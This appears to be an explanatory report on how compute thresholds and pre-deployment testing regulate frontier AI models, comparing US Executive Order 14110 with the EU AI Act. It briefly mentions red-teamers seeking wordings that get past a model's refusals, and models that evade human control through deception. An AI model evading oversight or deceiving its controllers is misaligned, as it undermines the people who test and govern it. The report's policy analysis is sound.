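# Compute Thresholds and Voluntary Testing of Frontier AI Models

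## How compute thresholds and pre-deployment testing work

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which the law places duties on an AI model's developer. Pre-deployment testing examines a model's dangerous abilities and safeguards before its release. Since 2023, governments have used both to learn about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 operations. A US executive order of October 2023 set one of 10^26, but President Trump revoked the order on taking office in January 2025. Government testing has mostly been voluntary. Companies give a public institute early access to a model, and the institute's staff try to find out what the model can do.

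Compute thresholds and pre-deployment testing both respond to governments' lack of information about AI models. A developer knows its model's size, training data and internal test scores, and which results worried its staff, while a government knows only what the company publishes, which is often little. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), a study by invited experts for the European Commission's research centre, reports that the Chinese firm DeepSeek was the only company with new reasoning models that had shared detailed information about training methods or compute use. Much of the study's guidance therefore came from general lessons, limited data and informal conversations with company employees. Most public bodies start with less information than these experts had.

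A government in this position has to decide which models deserve its attention and then obtain the facts about them. There are far too many models to examine each one. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo et al., 2025) puts the number of models trained with more than 10^23 operations at two in 2017 and over 200 at the time of writing.

### Training compute and how to estimate it

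Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication. FLOP per second, the figure chip makers advertise, measures a chip's speed.

For a language model the usual estimate needs two numbers:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts, and D is the number of training tokens, the words and fragments of words in the training text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations each parameter takes part in for every token. About two of these, a multiplication and an addition, happen when the model makes a prediction, and about four more happen when the training program works out how to correct that parameter. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, applies this standard approximation to fifteen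 models.

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, makes a convenient example because Meta published the inputs. According to Meta's Llama Team (2024), in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, it has 405 billion parameters and its main training run used 15.6 trillion tokens. So:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta gives the same figure, which is almost four times the European threshold and a little more than a third of the former American one. A model of that size would reach 10^25 after training on about 4 trillion tokens, and 10^26 after about 41 trillion. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, at 3.14 × 10^23, about 1/120 of Meta's figure.

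For mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only part of the network, N in the formula is the number of parameters active for a given token. Trinity Large, one of the models in the *UberWeb* table, has 400 billion parameters and 17 trillion training tokens, similar to Llama 3.1 405B. But only 13 billion of its parameters are active at a time, so the estimate is 1.3 × 10^24. Using all 400 billion would give about 4.1 × 10^25 and wrongly place the model above the European threshold.

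Training compute can also be estimated from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the running time and the speed the chips achieved. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of one Nvidia A100 chip, which at its rated 312 trillion operations per second performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. Reaching 10^25 in that week would take about 53,000 such chips running at full speed. Real chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so the estimate depends on an accurate figure for utilisation. One of the European Commission's worked examples, reproduced in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, puts 370,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips at 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, which implies about half the chip's rated speed.

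Providers in the EU may use either method but must keep records of how they arrived at their number, as the law firm WilmerHale explains in *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Erben and colleagues propose requiring both estimates, since a wide gap between them would suggest that something was wrong with the declaration.

### What is hard to count

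Meta's figure covers pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then fine-tune the model on smaller sets of chosen examples and use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task and is trained to produce more like those that score well. Producing these attempts can take up much of the computation in reinforcement learning, and 6 × N × D, applied to the pre-training text, doesn't count any of it.

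Heim and Koessler recommended that regulators leave out fine-tuning compute too, for three reasons. First, the research that links compute to performance concerns pre-training. Second, fine-tuning usually took around 1% of pre-training compute, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of, apart from one small robotics model. Third, developers fine-tune the same model repeatedly, often in companies that did not make it, so measuring the compute each time would be a heavy burden for little gain. They conceded that such work after pre-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, but thought that regulators should allow for this when setting the threshold and testing the model.

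The second of these reasons has held up least well. In 2025 Erben and colleagues, including Heim, wrote that the link between pre-training compute and capability had weakened and that the stages of development overlapped. They proposed counting by default all compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters of the model in use, with listed exceptions. They acknowledged that they would probably have given different advice a year earlier. The AI Act already leans towards the broad count, with a recital that mentions pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training text produced by another model).

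Synthetic data raises a problem of attribution which I doubt any formula will settle neatly.

Meta used Llama 3.1 405B to improve its smaller models during their later training. The smallest has 8 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. By the formula, that took 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly a fiftieth of the large model's total. The small model clearly benefited from the large run, but its compute is far below 10^25 FLOP unless the large run is counted as well.

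Modified models raise a similar problem. Under the Commission's rough rule, as summarized in Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, a company that alters someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the alteration uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, a very large project in its own right.

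Heim and Koessler thought the imprecision did not matter very much, because the compute used to train leading models was growing about fourfold a year, and at that pace an error of 30% amounts to about two months of growth. That is a fair argument for most models, but it is less reassuring for a company whose estimate is just above or below the threshold.

### The argument for compute as a first filter

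The argument for using a compute threshold is that a regulator can learn how much compute a model will use before it is trained, but nobody can measure what the model can do until it exists. Companies must plan their compute before they commit tens of thousands of chips to a run. Erben and colleagues estimated that a developer would normally know one to three weeks before the final pre-training begins that the model will cross a threshold. A government can then ask for precautions during training, such as protection against theft of the model.

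Compute also correlates with cost. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting chips for a training run costs about $7 million at 10^25 operations and about $70 million at 10^26. These estimates assume optimistic prices and exclude staff and earlier experiments. A high threshold therefore doesn't affect universities and small firms. This advantage shrinks as chips improve, because the same sum buys more operations each year.

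The most important and most disputed claim is that more compute means a more capable model. It is based on scaling laws, which are observed relationships between training compute and a model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors. The argument is that more compute goes with lower loss, lower loss with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk. Heim and Koessler grant that each of these correlations is loose and call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. Some small specialised models, in biology for instance, may be dangerous even though they use a tiny fraction of the compute.

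Both papers regard compute thresholds as hard to evade, because a company that cuts compute and changes nothing else gets a weaker model. But better methods can make up for less compute. Pistillo and colleagues cite estimates that better algorithms had the same effect as doubling the compute budget every nine months, and they expect some firms to find creative ways of accounting for their compute. Outside checks are possible when a developer rents its compute, because cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour. When a developer owns its data centres, there is no such third party, and the regulator has to trust the developer's declaration.

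Both papers conclude that the compute threshold should work as an initial filter to select models for closer scrutiny. Heim and Koessler add that the cruder the measure, the less burdensome and more provisional the duties based on it should be. A FLOP count can reasonably justify requiring a developer to notify a regulator or carry out a risk assessment, but an order to withhold a model needs better evidence. They point to the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks they pose. The user count identifies platforms where any harm would be large, but it does not establish that they are harmful.

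Experts disagree about this more than the two papers might suggest. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), 166 people from government, industry, universities and civil society rated statements in autumn 2024 on a scale from −2 to 2. They agreed that compute alone should not determine whether a system poses unacceptable risk (1.20). Their average rating on whether there should be compute thresholds at all was close to neutral (0.28), and this statement divided them more than any other in the survey. Respondents from private companies leaned slightly against using compute to select systems for scrutiny (−0.17), while the others favoured it (0.79). Only about a fifth of the sample came from private companies, so the gap is suggestive at most.

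### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

A threshold can also be based on capability or risk. A capability threshold is a level of measured ability at which a duty or safeguard begins, such as the ability to break into well-defended computer networks without human help. A risk threshold is a limit on the probability and severity of harm. Other industries have long used such limits. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites the American aviation rule that failures which prevent a safe landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours.

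In principle, regulators would set thresholds by risk, since risk is what they care about, but nobody can yet estimate the risk from an AI model nearly as reliably as engineers can in aviation. That risk depends on who might misuse the model and how well society can defend itself, as well as on the model. Koessler and colleagues therefore propose that companies state how much risk is tolerable, work out which abilities would push risk past that level, and add safeguards or pause if a model reaches those abilities. Under this proposal, compute serves only to identify the models worth testing.

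### A pre-deployment test, step by step

Applying a capability threshold requires testing the model. Details vary between institutes and much of the work is confidential, but government tests generally go through the same stages.

Pre-deployment testing starts with access. Under a voluntary scheme, the company and the institute sign an agreement on which models the institute will see, for how long, how it will protect trade secrets and who may read the results. Where testing is compulsory, a statute or order has to settle these points. An outside tester can do little without access, and Pistillo and colleagues note that developers have been reluctant to grant it generously.

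The company then supplies a version of the model, usually through a remote connection so that the model stays on the company's machines. The choice of version affects what testers can learn. Meta's engineers added tool use and safety measures to Llama 3 after pre-training, and saw strong gains in coding and reasoning at the same stage. Testers with an early version may therefore miss abilities that the public will get, while testers with only the finished product may see refusals and learn little about what the model could do without its safeguards. Ideally, testers have both a version with the safeguards removed, to measure ability, and the release version, to check whether the safeguards work.

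Testing takes two main forms. In benchmarking, evaluators give the model a fixed set of problems and record a score. In red-teaming, specialists attack the model more freely, for instance by looking for wordings that get past its refusals. Benchmark scores are easier to compare, but the questions may have been in the model's training data, and small changes in wording can shift the result. Red-teaming is more thorough but costs more, and two good teams may reach different conclusions. Pistillo and colleagues point out that, with any method, evaluators can show that a model has an ability but can hardly prove that it lacks one. Tests for help with biological weapons also require rare expertise and sensitive security information, which is a good reason for a government to do some of this work itself.

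After testing, the institute reports its findings to the developer. The developer may fix a weak safeguard, restrict who can use the model, delay the release, or release the model unchanged. In a purely voluntary scheme the developer decides, although it may have already published a policy committing it to certain protections if a model has certain abilities. If the developer keeps training the model after the test, the findings describe an earlier version, and the institute may have to test again.

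### Five questions for every regime

Laws, orders and agreements in this field differ in so many details that a common set of questions helps to compare them:

1. What triggers the duty? It may be training compute, a measured capability, the developer's revenue or spending (an entity-based trigger), or simply a company's signature on an agreement.
2. What must the developer do? A reporting duty obliges it to give the government information, while other rules demand risk assessments, security measures or access for testers.
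3. Who tests the model: the developer, a private evaluator or a public institute?
4. Can anyone stop the release? Under licensing a developer needs government approval to train or release a model. Under a reporting duty it does not.
5. Is it law, or a promise that the company may withdraw?

A compute threshold and a test serve different purposes, so their results can combine in almost any way. Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, which is enough to place it under a European rule, but that figure doesn't show whether the model can help someone write malicious software. A test can provide evidence about that, but a government needs some other way to decide which of several hundred models to test.

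A legislature may combine compute thresholds with pre-deployment testing by requiring tests of every model trained with more than a certain amount of compute. It may also use a threshold alone, so that developers of models above it only have to notify the authorities. An institute can test the models of a few well-known companies by agreement, without a compute threshold. A law may also use neither, for example by requiring every AI company above a certain revenue to publish its safety policy.

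## The United States, 2023–2025: mandatory reporting above 10^26 operations

The United States began with eight voluntary commitments on AI safety, which seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made at the White House on 21 July 2023. *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (White House, 2023) describes the commitments as only a first step towards binding obligations, and the companies intended to keep them until regulation covered the same issues. The administration was already preparing an executive order, according to that day's fact sheet, which the policy tracker AGORA reproduces as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

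### The July 2023 commitments and their record

The companies promised to red-team their major new models, using both their own staff and outsiders, for risks that included biological weapons, hacking, self-replication and bias. None promised to let a government test its models. The companies also agreed to share information about dangers with each other and with governments, and to publish each important model's abilities, limits and safety evaluations. They would guard unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that would let anyone who copied them run the model. They also promised to reward people who report flaws, label AI-generated images and sound, research social risks, and use AI against problems such as cancer.

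The commitments used no compute threshold. Those concerning particular models applied only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples of that frontier. The text did not explain how to measure overall power. Read literally, this scope excluded every model then on sale, and a company that stayed slightly behind the leader would never have had a model covered. Eight more companies signed in September, including IBM, Nvidia and Adobe. For them, *Voluntary AI Commitments* (White House, 2023) changed the test to models more powerful than the company's own best. Apple joined in July 2024.

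Nobody set up a way to check whether the companies kept their commitments. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to check from outside in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 signatories. A company earned a point only if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that it had met the indicator, so press reports and leaks did not count. Two of the researchers independently scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

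The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 points out of 30 (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), while Apple came last with four points (13%). The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven scored zero. The study's abstract gives the average for this commitment as 17% and its results section gives 22.9%, but the company scores fit the lower figure. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with government, because they had signed agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. They were also the only companies to show red-teaming across all the listed risks.

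These scores measure disclosure at least as much as conduct. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish anything, so a zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence. A company may have good reasons to say little about how it protects its model weights. Some high scores are also too generous. The average for labelling AI-generated content was 92%, but companies with no image or audio models received those points automatically.

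The study also cannot show that the commitments changed companies' behaviour. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the July group scored higher because its existing business practices fitted the commitments better. They recommend that future commitments state what would count as fulfilment and require companies to report on their progress, for instance after six months.

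### What Executive Order 14110 required

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, and section 4.2 made it compulsory to report some of this information. The order gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require reports from companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, "potential dual-use foundation models" (*Executive Order 14110*, Federal Register, 2023). It defined these as broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform very well, or could easily be modified to perform very well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model could meet the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against such uses.

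That is a capability threshold, which is no use before a model exists, so the order told the Secretary to set technical conditions for reporting and to update them regularly. Until then, the duty applied to:

- any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations;
- any model trained mainly on biological sequence data with more than 10^23 operations;
- any computing cluster in a single data centre with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for AI training and network links of over 100 gigabits per second.

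The cluster figure is consistent with the first model figure, since a cluster of that size running at full speed would perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or between eleven and twelve days. At half speed it would need a little over three weeks. Building one would take about 320,000 of the A100 chips described earlier.

The biological threshold is a thousand times lower than the general one, presumably because small specialised models can be dangerous. It therefore applies to much smaller developers. At the prices Heim and Koessler assumed, a training run of 10^23 operations would cost about $70,000, which a university laboratory could afford.

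A company with a covered model had to report its current and planned training, who owned and held the model's weights, and how it protected the training process and the weights from attack. It also had to report the results of red-teaming and any steps taken in response. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any red-teaming on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, self-replication and the use of software or tools to influence real or virtual events. Owners of large clusters had to report the clusters' locations and total computing power.

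Section 4.2 contained no approval step, so a company could report alarming test results and release the model the next day without violating the section. The interim wording also did not require companies to run tests, since it covered only red-teaming "that the company has conducted".

The order also used 10^26 when it told Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that might help with cyberattacks. It based those rules on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a different statute from the one it used to require reports from developers.

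### The Defense Production Act

The reporting duty for developers was based on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Presidents typically use it to have manufacturers fill government orders first or to pay for new production capacity. Section 705 also lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", and demand reports, inspect records and take sworn testimony, as far as this is necessary or appropriate to enforce or administer the Act. The section expressly includes studies of whether American industry can support national defence. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security already surveyed industries under this power.

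The order stopped at reporting because Section 705 of the Defense Production Act lets the government demand information from a company but does not let it make the company wait for permission to train or release a model. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) concluded that a robust system for tracking and licensing frontier models would almost certainly need new legislation, though it counted the Act among the most promising existing powers for achieving part of this. A later analysis in Lawfare points out that how far the Act can be used depends on what the government demands, because its main powers of compulsion were designed for steel mills and tank factories.

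Even for reporting, Commerce had to connect AI safety with defence production. It did so in a September 2024 proposed rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (Federal Register, 2024). Commerce argued that makers of military equipment, signals-intelligence devices and cybersecurity software were already using AI, so the government had to know whether enough advanced models were being built and whether they were reliable and secure enough for defence work. It added that the government also had to prepare the defence industry for enemies or terrorists who might use such models. That last reason comes closest to the worry behind the order, but Commerce still had to present the test results partly as a guide to whether the defence industry needed more investment.

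Critics thought the connection too weak. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, argued before a House subcommittee in March 2024 that the Act exists to increase production, and that the order would if anything discourage it by placing new burdens on large models (Chilson, 2024, *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*). He added that the Constitution gives lawmaking to Congress, which was then considering dozens of AI bills, and that a president could not get around Congress with a general reference to the Act. He also objected that the Act is an emergency power and that there was no emergency. The order did not identify one, and its "ongoing" duties had no end date.

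Twenty state attorneys general had already written to the Commerce Secretary to say that the reporting scheme lacked legal authority. At a House of Representatives hearing the following month, a member from South Carolina called this use of the Act "executive overreach and, quite frankly, illegal".

The passages of section 705 that Commerce relied on do not mention an emergency, and they expressly allow industry studies, which need not be short. The objection about purpose is harder to answer. Section 705 supports demands for information that serve the Act's own aims, and testing whether a chatbot helps amateurs make a pathogen is quite different from studying industrial capacity. The National Taxpayers Union, in *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing*, objected that Congress almost certainly never meant the Act to give the president licensing power over new technologies.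 That may well be right, but section 4.2 did not claim that power.

### How officials justified 10^26

Section 4.2 gives no reason for setting the threshold at 10^26 operations. The closest thing to an official justification appeared almost a year later in the proposed rule, where Commerce wrote that the threshold "currently exceeds all or virtually all models in use" and cited data from the research group Epoch AI. That statement was part of Commerce's explanation of why the rule would not harm small businesses. It compares the threshold with the models in use in 2024 but does not explain how officials chose it in 2023.

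A second-hand account of the drafters' thinking comes from an Associated Press report of September 2024, ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?* The people who had written such thresholds in Washington and California acknowledged that they were an imperfect starting point for separating the best existing systems from a more powerful next generation. No publicly available model had reached 10^26, although some companies had probably started to build one. (The article describes the threshold as operations per second, but the order counts the total.)

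Any more specific account is a reconstruction by outsiders. Understanding AI's *Joe Biden's ambitious plan to regulate AI, explained* called the number arbitrary and compared it with a rumoured 2 × 10^25 operations for GPT-4. If that figure is right, the threshold was five times the compute of the best-known model of 2023. At the fourfold annual growth that Heim and Koessler estimated for leading models, training compute would rise from that level to the threshold in about fourteen months. These figures suggest that the threshold would apply to the next generation of models, whether or not anyone in the White House did this calculation.

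In March 2024 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* that very few American companies had probably spent $100 million on a single training run, while many, including some in Europe, had spent more than $10 million. He therefore predicted that the European threshold would catch far more companies than its drafters expected. His cost figures were guesses, but they imply that the American threshold would affect only a handful of rich companies.

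There is reasonable evidence that 10^26 lay above the models in use and was meant to catch their successors. Nothing in the order or the proposed rule suggests that officials had found a particular danger beginning at 10^26. Sara Hooker, who led research at the nonprofit arm of the AI company Cohere, wrote that there was "no clear scientific support" for using such numbers as a proxy for risk. The venture capitalist Ben Horowitz asked what would happen if curing cancer needed a model of that size. His objection has less force against the federal order, which would have required the developer to report such a model but allowed the work to continue.

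*Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, from the policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, argued that a fixed threshold would eventually cover much of the industry, while a rising one would miss smaller companies that had caught up. Banks generally want to grow even when size brings more regulation, but AI companies want to use less compute regardless of regulation because it costs them money. The newsletter accepted that reporting duties at the frontier could still be useful, so it mostly objected to rules stricter than section 4.2.

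### The proposed rule of September 2024

The order's interim thresholds were meant to last only until Commerce set its own. Its Bureau of Industry and Security published a proposal on 11 September 2024 that kept 10^26 for general models and left biological models to a separate survey with a threshold of 10^23. The proposal made bigger changes to the definition of a cluster, raising the minimum network speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second and dropping the requirement that the machines be in a single data centre.

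The proposal also addressed some questions about how to count operations. It would count a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, as in the standard formula for language models. "Training" included pre-training and later stages such as reinforcement learning from human feedback. But the reporting duty applied to a training "run" above 10^26 operations, and the proposal did not specify whether a company had to add separate stages together. A developer that used 8 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning could have argued that neither run crossed the threshold.

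Each quarter, a company would have had to email the bureau if it was carrying out a covered training run or acquiring a covered cluster, or planned to do so within six months. A notice due on 15 April, for example, would list plans up to 15 October. The bureau would then send questions on the subjects listed in the order, and the company would have 30 days to answer. If its reply was incomplete, it would have 14 days to supply the missing information, or seven days if the reply only needed clarifying. After reporting an activity, a company with nothing new to declare would have to confirm this for seven quarters before it could stop.

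The duty extended to American companies' foreign branches and to anyone located in the United States, and a university could count as a company. But the bureau expected between zero and 15 companies to exceed the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology firms. This range is surprisingly wide, given that the bureau had surveyed the leading developers eight months earlier.

The bureau estimated the burden at a combined 5,000 hours a year for all new respondents and gave no dollar figure. Divided among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly eight weeks of one employee's time. This burden is trivial for companies that can spend tens of millions of dollars on a training run. The stronger objections concerned legal authority and secrecy.

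The bureau called the information "extremely sensitive". A central file on every frontier model's security measures and dangerous abilities would be an obvious target for spies. The bureau asked the public how it should collect and store the reports, whether quarterly notices were suitable, and where to set the technical thresholds. Comments closed on 11 October 2024.

When it announced the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security said the information would be vital for ensuring that AI met "stringent standards for safety and reliability". The rule set no such standards, and if an answer raised concerns, it allowed the bureau only to ask for more detail.

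### What Commerce collected before the revocation

Commerce began collecting information before the rule was in place. On 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline, it sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning dual-use foundation models. The Federal Register notice confirms that Commerce received responses, but does not say how many companies answered or what they reported. The quarterly system was meant to update these answers and add companies that had not taken part.

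The public can't judge whether the survey was useful, because the Defense Production Act forbids the government to publish companies' answers unless the president decides that withholding them would harm national defence. This protection makes it easier for companies to be frank, but it also means there is almost no public evidence of what officials learned from the first compulsory American reports on frontier models or how they used them.

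President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Commerce had not finished the reporting rule, and AGORA's entry for *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) lists it as never finalized. The revocation removed the instruction to collect reports, but it left the Defense Production Act in place and did not cancel the companies' 2023 voluntary commitments, which predated the reporting duty.

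In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department also used the 10^26 threshold in an export rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. The rule mainly restricted sales of advanced chips, but companies would also have needed a licence to send the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations to many foreign destinations. Models with openly published weights were exempt.

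Under this rule, the 10^26 threshold triggered a form of licensing, which Commerce could impose through its power over exports. A company would still have needed no approval to train a model or release it in the United States. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, shortly before companies had to comply with its main requirements. By then, California's legislature had already copied the threshold into a bill of its own.

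## The European Union: legal duties above 10^25 operations

The European Union set its threshold at a tenth of the American one and put it in a statute, which a new leader cannot immediately revoke. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models began a year later. The European Commission, whose AI Office supervises these models, has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026.

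### How the threshold entered the AI Act

The Commission's original proposal, from April 2021, had no compute threshold and no rules for general-purpose models. It regulated AI by its use, with strict requirements for systems that sort job applicants or decide who gets credit. That approach suits language models badly, because the same model can write poems, screen CVs or look for flaws in software, and its developer cannot know which of these a customer will use it for. The member states' position of December 2022 left most of the rules for such models to later legislation, but OpenAI had released ChatGPT a few days earlier, and general-purpose models soon dominated the negotiations.

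In June 2023 the European Parliament adopted its position, which would have placed duties on every provider of a "foundation model", the usual term at the time for a broadly trained model that others can adapt. Providers would have had to reduce foreseeable risks, involve independent experts, check their training data and register the model in an EU database. The duties did not depend on size, so a start-up with a modest language model would have had much the same ones as OpenAI.

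Spain, which chaired the member states' talks that autumn, proposed regulating foundation models in tiers. All of them would have transparency duties, and a smaller group of "very capable" models would also undergo outside red-teaming and risk assessment. Parliament's negotiators were broadly willing to accept this. The law still had to define where the upper tier began, and training compute was one of the few properties of a model that lawmakers could express as a number.

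In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models in any tier. They argued in a joint paper that the risk lay in how people applied AI, so the Act should regulate applications rather than the underlying technology. For foundation models they proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would publish model cards, which describe a model's abilities, limits and test results, and would face no sanctions at first. Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, which both hoped to compete with American companies, had argued against strict rules. Leading members of the Parliament rejected codes without sanctions as too weak.

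The negotiators agreed on the rules for models early in their final round of talks, held from 6 to 8 December 2023. Parliament got binding duties, though the heavier ones applied only to the upper tier. Codes of practice became the normal way to comply, as the three governments wanted, but they were backed by a law and fines. The Act calls the upper tier "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" and presumes that a model belongs to it once its training compute exceeds 10^25 operations.

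### Why 10^25

The Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, describe training compute as one relevant way to approximate a model's capabilities. They call 10^25 operations an initial threshold, without linking it to any particular danger, and say the Commission should adjust it as algorithms and chips improve.

In a fact sheet published days after the deal, the Commission said more specifically that 10^25 captured the most advanced models at the time, namely GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. It considered extra duties reasonable because nobody yet understood the abilities of such models well enough. A year later, the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) again gave the aim as capturing the most advanced models, and put the cost of training one at tens of millions of euros.

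European officials chose their threshold by looking at existing models, much as the Americans seem to have done, but set it just below the compute used to train the leading models instead of above it. If the rumoured figure of 2 × 10^25 operations for GPT-4 is right, its training used twice the threshold.

A higher threshold would have stayed close to the frontier for longer. At the fourfold annual growth that Heim and Koessler estimated, the leading models would use about 3 × 10^26 operations two years after GPT-4, or thirty times the European threshold. A model just above 10^25 would by then be well behind them, but its provider would still have the duties written for the most advanced models.

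The argument for a lower threshold starts from efficiency. Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* points out that an efficient model may develop more dangerous abilities than an inefficient one just above the threshold. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, is an example. It has 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, so the standard formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold. Yet it competed with some of the best American models. A threshold of 3 × 10^24 would have covered DeepSeek-V3, but also many models that raise no concern.

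A threshold of 10^25 operations covers some unremarkable models and misses some remarkable ones, and no other single number would avoid both problems. The drafters therefore made the threshold a presumption.

### Classification, rebuttal and designation

According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model falls into the systemic-risk category if it has "high-impact capabilities" or if the Commission designates it as equivalent. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have them.

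Read literally, the definition also covers a model below the threshold that performs as well as the leading models. But a provider would need an agreed way to measure that performance, and a compute estimate is much easier to make and check.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. It can often learn this before the model exists because training takes considerable planning, according to a recital quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons. In its guidelines, the Commission therefore expects providers to estimate training compute before the main pre-training run starts. Under the abandoned Commerce rule, American companies would have reported their plans up to six months ahead. The European notice comes later but still normally precedes release.

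When notifying the Commission, the provider may argue that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that this argument must rest on the model's capabilities. Benchmark results well below those of the leading models would be the obvious evidence. The provider must prove its case, and the extra duties apply while the Commission considers it. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model remains classified as posing systemic risk.

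This rebuttal procedure is in some tension with the fixed threshold. High-impact capabilities are defined by comparison with the best models, so the standard rises whenever a stronger model appears, while the threshold stays at 10^25 operations. As the frontier advances, more providers above the threshold can truthfully say that their models do not match it, and rebuttals that the drafters meant to be exceptional could become routine.

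The Commission can also add a model to the category, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a panel of independent scientists. The Commission must consider the criteria in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models*, which begin with the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the training compute. The remaining criteria cover the kinds of input and output (such as biological sequences), test results, autonomy and access to tools, and the number of users. The Act presumes that a model has a large effect on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered businesses in the Union can use it, a figure kept from the 2023 talks on widely used systems.

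A designated provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. The Commission appointed the scientific panel's members only in June 2026, so the panel's route is fairly new in practice.

The Commission can also raise or lower the threshold, or add benchmarks to it. Under Article 51(3), reproduced by activeMind.legal, it does this through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that needs no new vote on the AI Act. Parliament and the member states then have three months to object, and they can extend that period by another three. This process is far quicker than amending a statute, but still slow compared with the growth of training compute.

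### The duties above the threshold

Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Free and open-source models are exempt from some of the documentation duties unless they have systemic risk, so Meta could not avoid those duties for a model like Llama 3.1 405B by publishing its weights.

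Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk:

- The provider must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, and document the results.
- It must assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, whether they come from the model's development, release or use.
- It must record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, together with possible remedies.
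- It must protect the model and the machines that hold it against theft and attack.

According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the Commission's list of large-scale harms includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

The provider carries out or commissions these tests itself. It does not need the Commission's approval before training or releasing a model, so this is not a licensing regime. But the requirements go well beyond the American reporting duty of 2023, since a provider that runs no tests breaks the law.

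### The Code of Practice

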